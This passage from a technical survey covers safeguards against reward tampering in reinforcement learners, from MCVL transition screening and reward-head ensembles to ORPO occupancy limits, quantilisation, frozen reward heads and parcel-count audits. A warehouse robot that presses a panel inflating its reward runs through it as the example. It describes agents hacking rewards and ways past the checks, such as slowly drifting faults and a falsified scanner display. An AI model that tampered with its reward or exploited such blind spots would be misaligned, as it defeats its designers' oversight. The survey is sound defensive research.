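The proof guarantees a rejection only if $2\epsilon$ is below 5, which requires rollouts of about 100 steps. In this example, MCVL would also reject the press with 50-step rollouts. After 50 steps, the tampering policy is at the panel, where the value function still outputs 3.7, the value of walking back and delivering. Discounted over 50 steps, the score is 2.2, compared with 5 for delivering. The bound is conservative partly because the same frozen estimator scores both policies, so some of its errors cancel.

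An accuracy of 0.01 everywhere is hard to achieve, though. If the reward model predicts a single kind of delivery one step late, $\epsilon_R$ is 1, and $2\epsilon$ for 100-step rollouts rises from 4.9 to about 130. The guarantee is then no longer useful, even if MCVL still works. Nor is it useful for the distant shelf, where the reward model is wrong by 10.

### Experiments with seven kinds of inflated reward

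Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the grid worlds they added it to DDQN, which learns action values for a small set of actions. In MuJoCo they added it to TD3, which also trains a policy and can handle continuous movements.

| Environment | Task | How the observed reward goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell at the bottom gives +5, but an agent that keeps using it moves the box down |
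| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell costs reward only if a supervisor is present, which happens half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in a small region for 15 steps in a row gives +50 |
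| Ant | Walk forward | High contact force at high speed adds ten times the force to the reward |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A low front tip at high speed adds 1 for every millimetre below zero height |

Most of these are reward tampering or sensor faults. Absent Supervisor is closer to gaming, since nothing there interferes with the reward process.

Random actions soon trigger the faults in the grid worlds, so the seed data came from safe versions without them. In MuJoCo, random actions in the full environment were enough, with 30,000 steps in Reacher and 100,000 in each of the other two environments. Whether this would work in a warehouse depends on how rare the accident is. If a random step has a one-in-ten-million chance of pressing the panel, 100,000 steps have a 1% chance of including a press. If the chance per step is one in 100,000, that rises to 63%, and somebody would have to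 inspect the seed data.

Reacher is the closest match to the warehouse accident. The arm gets more reward the nearer its tip is to the target and the less force it uses. The target moves to a random place at the start of each 50-step episode, but the region that acts as a hidden button stays fixed. Random movements hardly ever hold the tip there for the 15 steps needed to press the button. TD3 typically discovers the button when a target lies inside the region, because the arm then presses it by reaching the target. After that, plain TD3 goes for the button even when the target is elsewhere. MCVL filtered out these transitions.

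Each comparison used 10 random seeds and tested MCVL against three other agents: the same learner without MCVL, an Oracle trained on the intended reward, and an agent that stopped learning after the seed data. The learners without MCVL hacked the reward, while MCVL's final performance was comparable to the Oracle's on all seven tasks. On the MuJoCo tasks, the agent that stopped learning did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL wasn't succeeding merely by blocking all change.

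In Opryshko and colleagues' evaluation on Ant, the unprotected TD3 earned less than the Oracle. They suspect that pursuing the rare steps with high contact forces doesn't lead to a stable gait. If so, just trying to reach those steps was enough to make the agent walk worse.

A variant of Box Moving tested whether MCVL also rejects harmless surprises by putting the +5 on the top cell, where collecting it doesn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL admitted all transitions and learned the best policy. This variant corresponds to the shelf beside the delivery route. None of the seven tasks corresponds to the distant shelf, where the agent can collect a new and genuine reward only by giving up its old one.

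### Why the check has to come before the learning

Opryshko and colleagues tested variants of the method in Box Moving. When the agent discarded every transition with a surprising reward, it also lost useful data and failed to reach the best performance. Running the full check on every transition worked about as well as checking only the surprising ones, but took more computation.

The most informative variant let the agent learn from every transition and compared its policy before and after each gradient step. This didn't reliably prevent hacking. A single step hardly changes the policy, so the comparison detects nothing at first. The policy changes only once the value function ranks the new behaviour higher, and by then the reward model has learned to predict the +5, so the change passes the check. In the warehouse, a check when the robot first turns towards the panel would also come too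 late, because the reward head would already predict the 10. MCVL avoids this by training a copy on the press while leaving the evaluator unchanged.

The forecast has to run for enough updates to change the copy's behaviour. Otherwise, the two policies score about the same, and MCVL may admit the transition. With too few updates in Box Moving, MCVL slowed the learning of the hack but didn't stop it. The main experiments used 500 updates in Box Moving and up to 10,000 in MuJoCo. A builder can choose the number by adding an artificial transition that changes the best policy and counting how many updates the learner needs to adopt the new policy.

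Work on a different kind of learner supports judging samples by their longer-term effects. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing one training sample would affect a PPO agent several rounds later. In the game LunarLander, some samples that looked harmful in the short term helped in the long run. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the paper's estimates had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effects of retraining without the data, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignored later training. All of these correlations are low, but the estimate avoids retraining the agent for every sample.

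Liu and colleagues' method would need changes before it could replace MCVL's forecasts. They derived it for PPO, and their filter scores each sample by whether it helps the policy at the end of a training window, as measured by observed reward. If that policy presses the panel, the filter would probably keep samples of the agent pressing it. A version that screens for tampering would have to use a frozen evaluator, as MCVL does.

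Another variant of MCVL kept the rejected transitions but replaced their rewards with a large penalty. This worked worse than discarding them, even though it gives the agent an explicit warning. The penalised transitions collect in the buffer, and both forecast copies train on them. When the agent next finds the hack, the copy that trains on the new transition also trains on the old penalties, so it doesn't learn to exploit the hack and the check has nothing to detect.

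With no seed data, MCVL did no better than plain DDQN. After 100 training steps in the safe version of Box Moving, some runs avoided the hack, and after 300 all of them did, although most hadn't yet learned the best policy for the safe version. The reward model seems to need to be only roughly accurate, at least in an environment this small.

### Costs and blind spots

On one slice of an H100 graphics processor, training in Reacher took 135 minutes with MCVL and 75 without it. Training with MCVL therefore took 1.8 times as long in Reacher, compared with 3.0 times in Ant and 4.2 times in HalfCheetah. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the task, because freezing the reward model after training it on the seed data matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks.

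These slowdowns are moderate only because checks were rare. Each check requires $2l$ updates and $2kn$ rollout steps, or 20,000 updates and 10,000 steps in Reacher, while ordinary training makes one update per step. If the updates take most of the time, a 4.2-fold slowdown implies about one check every 6,000 steps. A warehouse robot whose reward model keeps failing to predict deliveries would trigger a check about every 20 steps, adding 1,000 updates per step. The method is therefore practical only once the model predicts ordinary rewards well.

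Raising $\delta_r$ reduces the number of checks but can let tampering through. Opryshko and colleagues used 0.05 in the grid worlds and Reacher, and 2.0 in Ant and HalfCheetah, where rewards are larger. With a threshold of 2.0 in the warehouse, a panel that reads 1.9 would pass without a check, even though a predicted reward of 0.068 is enough to draw the robot away from its parcels. A slowly drifting fault could also get past a low threshold. If the reading rises by 0.04 from one visit to the next and the reward model learns each new value before the next visit, no single transition exceeds a threshold of 0.05.

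Several failures came up while Opryshko and colleagues were developing the method:

- After a rejection, a second hacking transition in the same episode sometimes got through. The buffer no longer held the steps that connected it to the starting state, so the forecast copy couldn't learn how to reach it. This is why MCVL resets the environment. A robot that works without episodes could instead stop learning until somebody has returned it to a safe place.
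- With short rollouts, a hacking policy that stayed where it was sometimes outscored a good policy that first had to cross a stretch of low reward.
- An early version compared one forecast with the agent's current policy. Sometimes it admitted a hacking transition because the copy had trained for longer and had improved in other ways. The second forecast removes this advantage.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, comparisons that started from the current state were useless once a rock was in the goal area, because the agent couldn't get it out again. The rollouts therefore start from the environment's initial states.

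Detection also became less reliable when the full environment looked different from the safe one. Increasing the number of displayed supervisors from 1 to 10 did not change the task, but it made the reward model's predictions less accurate, and MCVL missed more hacks.

These experiments differ most from a real robot in their rollouts, nearly all of which used the environment's true dynamics. A warehouse robot doesn't have access to those. The one exception was a run of Box Moving that used a small network trained on 50 episodes of random actions to predict the dynamics, and it did as well as the run with true dynamics. Both policies are rolled out in the same model, so the model only has to rank them correctly, but Box Moving is a very simple test of this.

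In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. A model that predicted what the agent sees from inside the bucket would have shown every tomato as watered, and the reward model would have scored them as watered.

### Adapting the method to a planner

DDQN and TD3 don't plan, and the reward model in these experiments is used only to check new transitions. In DreamerV3 the reward head also guides behaviour, and its inputs are the internal states of a world model that keeps training on the same data. Opryshko and colleagues leave accurate world models for larger environments to future work, so applying the method to a planner like DreamerV3 would require new engineering.

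The judge has to include frozen copies of the world model and the value function as well as the reward head. After thousands of forecast updates, the world model may represent the panel differently, and a frozen reward head would then receive inputs that it never trained on. However, the forecast policy reads the states of the retrained world model, not the frozen one. The frozen model could generate camera images for the retrained one to encode, but this is slow, and it's impossible for agents such as MuDreamer that don't reconstruct images.

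A simpler method would keep the world model's representation and dynamics fixed during both forecasts and retrain only the reward head, the value function and the policy, so both forecasts would use the same internal states. But it would miss any change that the reward makes to the representation, which matters most in MuDreamer, where reward prediction helps to shape the representation.

The builder would also have to hold new sequences back until the check is finished, because the revised DreamerV3 puts the newest ones into the next batch. It trains on sequences of 64 steps, so removing one transition would leave a gap in the sequence. The builder could instead keep the images and actions but exclude the tampered reward from every loss, including the one that trains the value function on stored rewards. The connecting steps would stay in the buffer, so the world model would still learn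 the way to the panel. That might also help the forecasts catch a second press.

Each check would also need more computation. With Reacher's settings, the two copies make 20,000 updates per check. DreamerV3 makes one update for every 32 steps in Minecraft, so a single check would use as many updates as 640,000 steps of ordinary training. A MuZero-type agent would have to search at every step of every rollout. At 50 simulations per step, the 10,000 rollout steps would require 500,000 simulations. The warehouse bound also requires rollouts of 100 steps, much longer than the 16 steps on which DreamerV3 trains its policy, and the world model's errors build up over a rollout.

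These checks don't solve the tomato bucket problem. Suppose the panel makes the scanner report ten parcels, and the reward head has learned to count the parcels on the scanner's display. When the robot presses the panel, the head may predict 10 from the display alone. The reading then matches the prediction, and the transition enters the buffer unchecked. Checking every transition might not help either, because the frozen world model may have learned to predict the same display, which the frozen head would score as ten deliveries. The head that scores the forecasts needs an input that the panel can't falsify, such as a scale under the outbound belt.

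## Conservative planning and frozen reward heads

While screening keeps suspicious transitions out of training, conservative planning changes how the robot uses its predictions. It lowers the value of plans whose reward is uncertain or that depart far from behaviour the robot's designer trusts. A penalty on uncertainty works before the first press but wears off once the reward head has learned from that press. A limit on how far plans depart from trusted behaviour can still work afterwards, because it doesn't depend on what the head has learned.

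### Penalising disagreement between reward heads

A builder can estimate how uncertain a predicted reward is by training several reward heads from different random starting weights. The heads agree where data are plentiful, and each extrapolates in its own way where there are none. The planner then replaces the predicted reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives this as the general form for offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset.

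The table shows five invented heads predicting the reward for pressing the panel, with $\lambda = 1$ and the standard deviation as $u$.

| Situation | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any press | 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.9, −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.22 |
| After training on a press | 9.9, 10.1, 10.0, 9.8, 10.2 | 10.00 | 0.14 | 9.86 |
| After a press that two heads did not train on | 9.9, −0.3, 10.0, 9.8, −0.1 | 5.86 | 4.95 | 0.91 |

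Before any press, the heads' mean prediction for the panel is above 0.068, the level at which the robot leaves its parcels. A planner using the mean alone would therefore go to the panel even without an accidental press, but the disagreement penalty prevents this. After training on the press, the heads agree and the penalty almost vanishes. Lowering the panel's penalized reward below 0.068 would then take a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 70. With that weight, a disagreement of 0.0007 per step would cancel the 0.05 reward from parcels.

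The penalty fades because disagreement between models measures uncertainty caused by a lack of data (see the overview), and the press supplies the missing data. The heads can now predict the reading very well, but none of them has any data on whether the reading matches the intended reward.

Training each head on its own random half of the buffer delays this. After one press, the chance that all five heads have trained on it is 1 in 32. In the last row of the table, two heads have not trained on it, and a $\lambda$ of 1.2 would be enough to keep the robot away. Planning with the lowest of the five predictions would also work as long as at least one head had trained on none of the presses. But the chance that all five have trained on at least one press rises to 51% after three presses and 85% after five, so the delay lasts only a few more accidental presses.

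### What uncertainty-penalised planning assumes

The best-known method of this kind, *MOPO* (2020), applies the penalty to errors in the predicted next state. It needs an estimator $u$ that is never smaller than the world model's actual error. The paper proves that, with such an estimator, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to states where $u$ is small. If $u$ is 0 everywhere, MOPO finds the optimal policy.

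In the warehouse, little happens when the robot presses the panel, so a world model soon predicts the next state accurately and $u$ is close to 0. MOPO takes the recorded reward of 10 as correct, so its guarantee applies to observed reward, and the optimal policy it finds is to stay at the panel.

MOReL, a related method, builds a pessimistic version of the world in which uncertain transitions lead to an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. This discourages the agent from trying unfamiliar transitions, but pressing the panel becomes familiar once the robot has done it often enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a descendant that penalises each imagined transition by the world model's uncertainty and trains a policy with PPO for use on real robots.

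All three methods were designed for a fixed dataset. The policy's visits to a state add no data during training, so the model's uncertainty about that state doesn't fall and the penalty remains. The warehouse robot, however, keeps collecting data, so every accidental press reduces the model's uncertainty about the panel and shrinks the penalty.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take the idea to its theoretical limit. Their agent keeps a probability for every world model in a countable set and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models:

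$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to ask, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the mentor picks the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to 0.

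Their safety theorem shows that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can pick the set of models and $\beta$ so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes the event for the first time. The designer doesn't have to know what the event is. A robot built this way would very probably never be the first to press the panel, even if nobody had noticed the panel.

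The guarantee depends on the true environment being in the set of world models and the mentor's policy being in the set of mentor models. Rewards must also be bounded, and the observed ones must stay above some positive minimum. The exact agent is intractable, so a builder could only approximate it, and Cohen and Hutter do not prove that an approximation would keep the guarantee.

The theorem stops applying once the mentor has pressed the panel, because pressing then has a precedent. The world models predict observed reward, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the most probable ones come to agree with the true environment about whatever the agent goes on to experience. If the observed reward is still 10 after each press, even the most pessimistic of those models will predict 10, just as the five reward heads do.

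### How random exploration gets past the planner

The pessimistic agent explores only by deferring to its mentor. If a robot uses the same planning rule but also takes random actions, the safety theorem no longer applies, because a random action can press the panel even when the planner would reject it. Adding a disagreement penalty to DreamerV3 or MuZero leaves the same risk from random actions, although it probably makes accidents rarer by keeping the robot away from unfamiliar places.

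To close this gap, the robot could check every action, including exploratory ones, before carrying it out, and reject those on which the heads disagree too much. It would then also refuse to explore the forgotten shelf that holds the urgent parcels, so a person or a scripted policy would have to do the exploring.

Some exploration methods do the opposite and steer an agent towards uncertain places so that it learns about them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contrasts MOReL with two older algorithms of this kind, E³ and R-Max. If a builder added the disagreement in the table's first row as a bonus, pressing the panel would look worth 0.62, about nine times the threshold, before any accident had happened. A separate penalty is therefore not a reliable safeguard for a robot that explores with a bonus like this.

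### Limits on departure from a trusted policy

A limit on behaviour can work after all the heads have agreed on 10, because it compares what the robot does with a fixed reference policy, such as a scripted delivery round. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare policies by their occupancy measure $\mu$, the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises

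$$J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $J$ is the average discounted reward per step, $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the reward the agent can see, and

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

This divergence is large when a policy spends much of its time on things the reference rarely does.

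The theory assumes a correlation $r$ between the proxy and the intended reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and allows the two to differ in any way elsewhere. With $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy, the objective gives a lower bound on how much the intended reward improves over the reference policy.

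Suppose the scripted round bumps into the panel on one step in 1,000. Its observed reward averages 0.06 per step, of which 0.05 comes from parcels. On this round $\sigma$ is 0.38 and $r$ is 0.56, so $\lambda$ is 0.316. A robot that permanently abandons its parcels spends 74% of its discounted time pressing the panel, for an average observed reward of 7.40. The square root of the divergence is about 23.4, so the penalty is 7.39 and the plan scores 0.01. The scripted round has no penalty and scores 0.06, so the robot keeps delivering parcels.

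The margin is small, though. If the designer believes $r$ is 0.6, $\lambda$ falls to 0.306 and the panel scores 0.24. The correct value depends on intended rewards, which the designer would have to supply for a sample of steps.

If the reference policy never touches the panel, observed and intended reward match on everything it does, so $r$ is 1 and the formula sets $\lambda$ to 0. In theory the divergence for pressing is infinite, but software that multiplies an estimated divergence by 0 imposes no limit. The builder therefore has to keep $\lambda$ above 0 even when the two rewards match perfectly in the reference data.

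Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence with a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Limiting occupancy divergence led to better intended reward in all of their test environments. They compared this with the more common practice of limiting how far the probabilities of individual actions may drift. In some environments, they found it hard to set that limit so that it prevented reward hacking but still allowed a meaningful improvement. This may be because changing a single action can greatly change occupancy. The warehouse robot, for example, may take one wrong turn and spend the rest of its time somewhere else.

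Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that ORPO's protection against the worst case is weak. They consider every reward function with the given correlation and maximise the result under the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference, this amounts to maximising

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}.$$

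This predicts a worst-case loss of 0.05 per step for moving to the panel, after conversion back to ordinary reward, which is exactly what the robot would lose. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO across five environments. But their objective also favours the panel if the designer sets $r$ to 0.6. Their guarantee covers only policies that stick to things the reference sometimes does, because a correlation measured on the reference's behaviour gives no information about other behaviour.

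### Whether any penalty weight works

A limit that keeps the robot away from the panel may also keep it from delivering parcels better. To test for this conflict, Opryshko and colleagues trained three policies in each of their four grid worlds. The Frozen policy stopped learning after the safe training phase and served as the reference, the Hacking policy learned from the observed reward, and the Oracle learned from the intended reward. They then checked whether any $\lambda$ above 0 would make an ORPO-style objective rank the Oracle above both others.

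Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ be the observed returns of the Frozen, Hacking and Oracle policies, and let $D_H$ and $D_O$ be the last two policies' divergences from the Frozen one. When the Hacking policy is further from the reference than the Oracle is, the weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O} < \lambda < \frac{J_O - J_F}{D_O}.$$

Suppose a better route through the warehouse raises the observed reward from 0.06 to 0.07 per step and has a divergence of 0.5 from the scripted round. $\lambda$ has to be above 0.32 to stop the robot from preferring the panel, but below 0.02 to let it adopt the better route. No weight meets both conditions. One would exist only if the better route's divergence were below about 0.03.

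Opryshko and colleagues estimated returns and occupancies from 1,000 rollouts per policy. They turned the learned action values into two kinds of random policy. Soft-Q policies favour actions with higher values, and epsilon-greedy policies take a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise. They also tried KL as a second divergence. The table gives the percentage of 10 random seeds in which a suitable weight existed.

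| Grid world | Soft-Q, either divergence | Epsilon-greedy, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Epsilon-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results depend heavily on how the policies are randomised, so any single cell is weak evidence. A weight that works in one seed may not work in another, so even 60% overstates what a builder could achieve with one setting. However, the test ranks only three finished policies. Training with the penalty might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking, even if it falls short of the Oracle.

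These findings are compatible with the gains Laidlaw and colleagues report. A limit works well when good behaviour is close to the reference and tampering is far from it, or when tampering yields little reward. Here the panel yields about 200 times as much reward per step as parcels do, so a builder needs a reference that is already good at the task and should expect only small improvements over it.

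### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation limits how hard the agent optimises, without using a reference policy. Everitt and colleagues (2017) define such an agent for the corrupt-reward setting. It visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. If only a few of the listed states are corrupt, the agent will probably pick a good one.

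The bound follows from a short calculation. Suppose that at most $q$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupt and that high rewards are common, so that at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ states make the list. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most $q/((1-\delta)|S|)$, and any other state on the list gives at least $\delta$. The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits the long-run regret per step to

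$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With two corrupt states out of 100, this is 0.26. Under similar conditions, the agents that maximise observed reward or estimate the intended reward can have a regret of 0.99.

Ordinary exploration noise does not give this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that mixes in random actions reaches the corrupt state more often than the quantilising agent, which picks each state half the time.

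Another experiment used a grid world with one corrupt tile, whose observed reward is 1 but whose intended reward is 0, and up to four goal tiles with an intended reward of 0.9 each. The table shows the average intended reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
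| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Empty tiles are worth 0.1, so all three thresholds should give the same list of tiles. Choosing evenly among them would average 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages, but the results for one goal fall far short at the two higher thresholds, so the agent evidently wasn't choosing evenly in those cases. Individual runs also varied widely, since an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

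Choosing at random among high-reward policies fails if many of them reach the same corrupt state. Policies seem a more natural choice than states because most agents can't earn reward by standing still. But the robot can walk to the panel by many routes, and each earns far more observed reward than any delivery round, so a random choice among the top policies would still send it to the panel.

Everitt and colleagues fix this by matching policies with non-overlapping sets of states that supply their reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy matched with that state's set. The panel can be in only one set, so the thousand routes no longer multiply its chances of being picked. The regret bound becomes $1-\delta(1-q/|S^\delta|)$, where $|S^\delta|$ is the total number of states in the sets. Everitt and colleagues call this agent unsuitable for practical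 use because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

The bound would in any case be too loose to be useful in the warehouse. With rewards rescaled so that the panel reads 1, parcels bring an average of 0.005 per step. Delivery rounds are on the list only if $\delta$ is at most 0.005, which makes the bound at least 0.995. Quantilisation needs many legitimate ways to get nearly as much reward as the tampered state gives, and the robot has none.

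### Freezing the reward head

The strictest choice is to stop training the reward head. A press then can't change the head's predictions, which breaks the loop at the second step. The robot can still improve its policy and value function, as long as both train on the frozen head's predictions and not on stored rewards.

Opryshko and colleagues tested a frozen reward model as a baseline on all seven of their tasks. They froze the model after training it on the seed data, added every transition to the buffer and kept training the learner on the frozen model's rewards. This differs from their Frozen policy, which stopped learning entirely. With only the reward model frozen, the learner matched the Oracle on five tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah.

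The frozen reward model failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst Oracle run. The observed return was also low, so the model was probably just wrong about the task. In Tomato Watering, the observed return rose above what watering alone could earn, while true performance fell. Opryshko and colleagues point out that comparing this result with MCVL's isn't fair, because MCVL had a model of the real tomatoes.

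On Ant, the baseline did as well as the Oracle on average, although its observed return was about 2.7 times that of MCVL. In one run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. Three of the baseline's ten runs on Ant ended below the worst Oracle run, compared with two for MCVL. On HalfCheetah, the counts were three for the baseline and one for MCVL.

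Freezing thus exchanges one risk for another. Suppose the frozen head wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1 per step in an empty corner 30 steps from the belt. This exceeds the 0.068 threshold, so the robot goes there. A head trained online would correct this error after some hundreds of unrewarded steps, but the frozen head never does, so the robot stays in the corner permanently.

### How much error a frozen head can have

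Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out how reward errors affect an agent that trains on imagined rollouts. If the head is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ in any situation, this can change the estimated return of a policy by up to

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma},$$

in addition to the effect of errors in the predicted states. At the robot's discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.05 can thus add up to 5, the whole value of delivering parcels. The full bound held in all 525 of their numerical tests. It was typically about 65 times larger than the actual gap, though in a few cases it was almost exact.

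Timor and colleagues prove that averaging over more imagined rollouts reduces the effect of random noise in the rewards but leaves systematic bias in place. If the reward head always overrates the corner, using a million rollouts instead of a thousand won't reduce that bias.

Collecting more data before freezing the reward head helps. In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that reward error fell almost in proportion to the amount of training data, while the error in predicted states fell much more slowly. This may be why a reward model trained only on seed data was often good enough for Opryshko and colleagues. But Timor and colleagues measured average error on data like the training data, whereas planning favours inputs where the head overestimates reward the most.

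*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests that such places nearly always exist. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite order. If the agent can vary its policy continuously, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The result doesn't show that training will find the two policies, or that the difference between them matters.

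The same paper therefore asks how large a reversal can be. Its safe horizon concerns errors in predicting the next state. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ now be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states. No two policies are then misranked by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

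The robot's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps. If its designer tolerates a reversal of 1, which is a fifth of the value of delivering parcels, $\delta$ can't exceed about 0.0001.

Timor and colleagues' reward term gives a similar condition for the reward head. If the world model is otherwise exact, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}/(1-\gamma)$ on both sides, so a tolerance of 1 at a horizon of 100 steps allows a reward error of 0.01. Planning tolerates reward errors better than state errors, because the effect of a reward error grows with the horizon, while that of a state error grows with the horizon's square. But a head that has learned the panel's 10 is wrong by 10, which allows a reversal of 10 even at a horizon of one step.

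A builder can reduce the risk by freezing several reward heads and penalising their disagreement. The heads don't train on the robot's accidental presses of the panel, so they keep disagreeing about it, and the penalised reward stays at −0.22 however often the robot presses it. The penalty also covers many of the errors that a policy could exploit in a single frozen head, but it would not cover an error that all the heads learned from the same seed data. Opryshko and colleagues tested only a single frozen model. The robot would also not learn the value of the urgent parcels on the shelf until somebody decided that the heads could safely train again.

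## Held-out reward checks, and repair after an event

Before a frozen reward head resumes training, or anyone trusts one that never stopped, someone needs to check whether its predictions still match the intended reward. The usual test compares the predictions with data the head did not train on. For the warehouse robot, the two easiest sources of such data both miss the panel.

### Why the obvious held-out sets fail

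The designer could record transitions before the robot starts work and check them by hand. Suppose this set holds 10,000 steps of ordinary delivery, and the head's average error on them is 0.01. After the robot has pressed the panel and retrained, the head predicts 10 for a press. The set contains no presses, so the error on it is still about 0.01.

Alternatively, the designer could keep a random tenth of the robot's own transitions out of training and test the reward head on them. After 1,000 presses, this tenth holds about 100 presses, each with a reading of 10. By then the head has learned from the other presses to predict 10, so the error on the held-out ones is almost zero. The error is large only before the head has learned this, and it shrinks as the robot tampers more.

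Better analysis of the same records can't fix this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a version of this claim for language models that train on an automatic verifier's verdicts. As with the two mirrored worlds, the records look the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, even if they include every gradient and network parameter. A monitor that reads only these records therefore raises an alarm equally often in both cases.

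The proof assumes that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the verdicts, so a useful check has to bring in such knowledge from outside.

### Counting parcels

Suppose a counter at the loading dock records every parcel that leaves the building. The robot never goes there, and the count never enters its reward. After each episode of 1,000 steps, the builder compares the count with the observed reward and with the sum of the head's predictions for that episode.

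| Episode | Parcels counted | Observed reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deliveries | 50 | 50 | About 50 |
| One accidental press, before the head trains on it | 50 | 60 | About 50 |
| Straight to the panel, after the head has learned | 0 | 9,700 | About 9,700 |

A gap between the count and the observed reward shows that something has inflated the reading, and a gap between the count and the predicted reward shows that the head has learned the inflated value. So the builder can catch the accident before it changes the robot's plans, if she checks the right episode.

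An automatic counter can cover every episode. If a person has to inspect the goods, the builder can afford only a sample. When a fraction $f$ of episodes involves the panel, the chance that $n$ random audits include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If the robot visits the panel in 1% of episodes, auditing 100 random episodes has a 63% chance of catching at least one visit, and auditing 300 has a 95% chance. If it visits in only 0.1% of episodes, 300 audits have a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Random audits are therefore good at finding repeated visits but will usually miss a single accident.

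Once the reward head predicts 10 for a press of the panel, the builder can do much better by auditing the states with the highest predicted reward. A legitimate step earns at most 1, so the panel ranks first and the first audit finds it.

This ranking can fail if the head can't distinguish a press from an ordinary pass and predicts a reward of only 0.1 at the panel. Every delivery step has a predicted reward of 1 and therefore ranks higher, even though 0.1 per step is enough to draw the robot away from its parcels. Ranking states by predicted return avoids this, because the predicted return is 10 for staying at the panel and 5 for delivering parcels. The builder can also look at where the planner's imagined rollouts end and send somebody there before the robot sets out.

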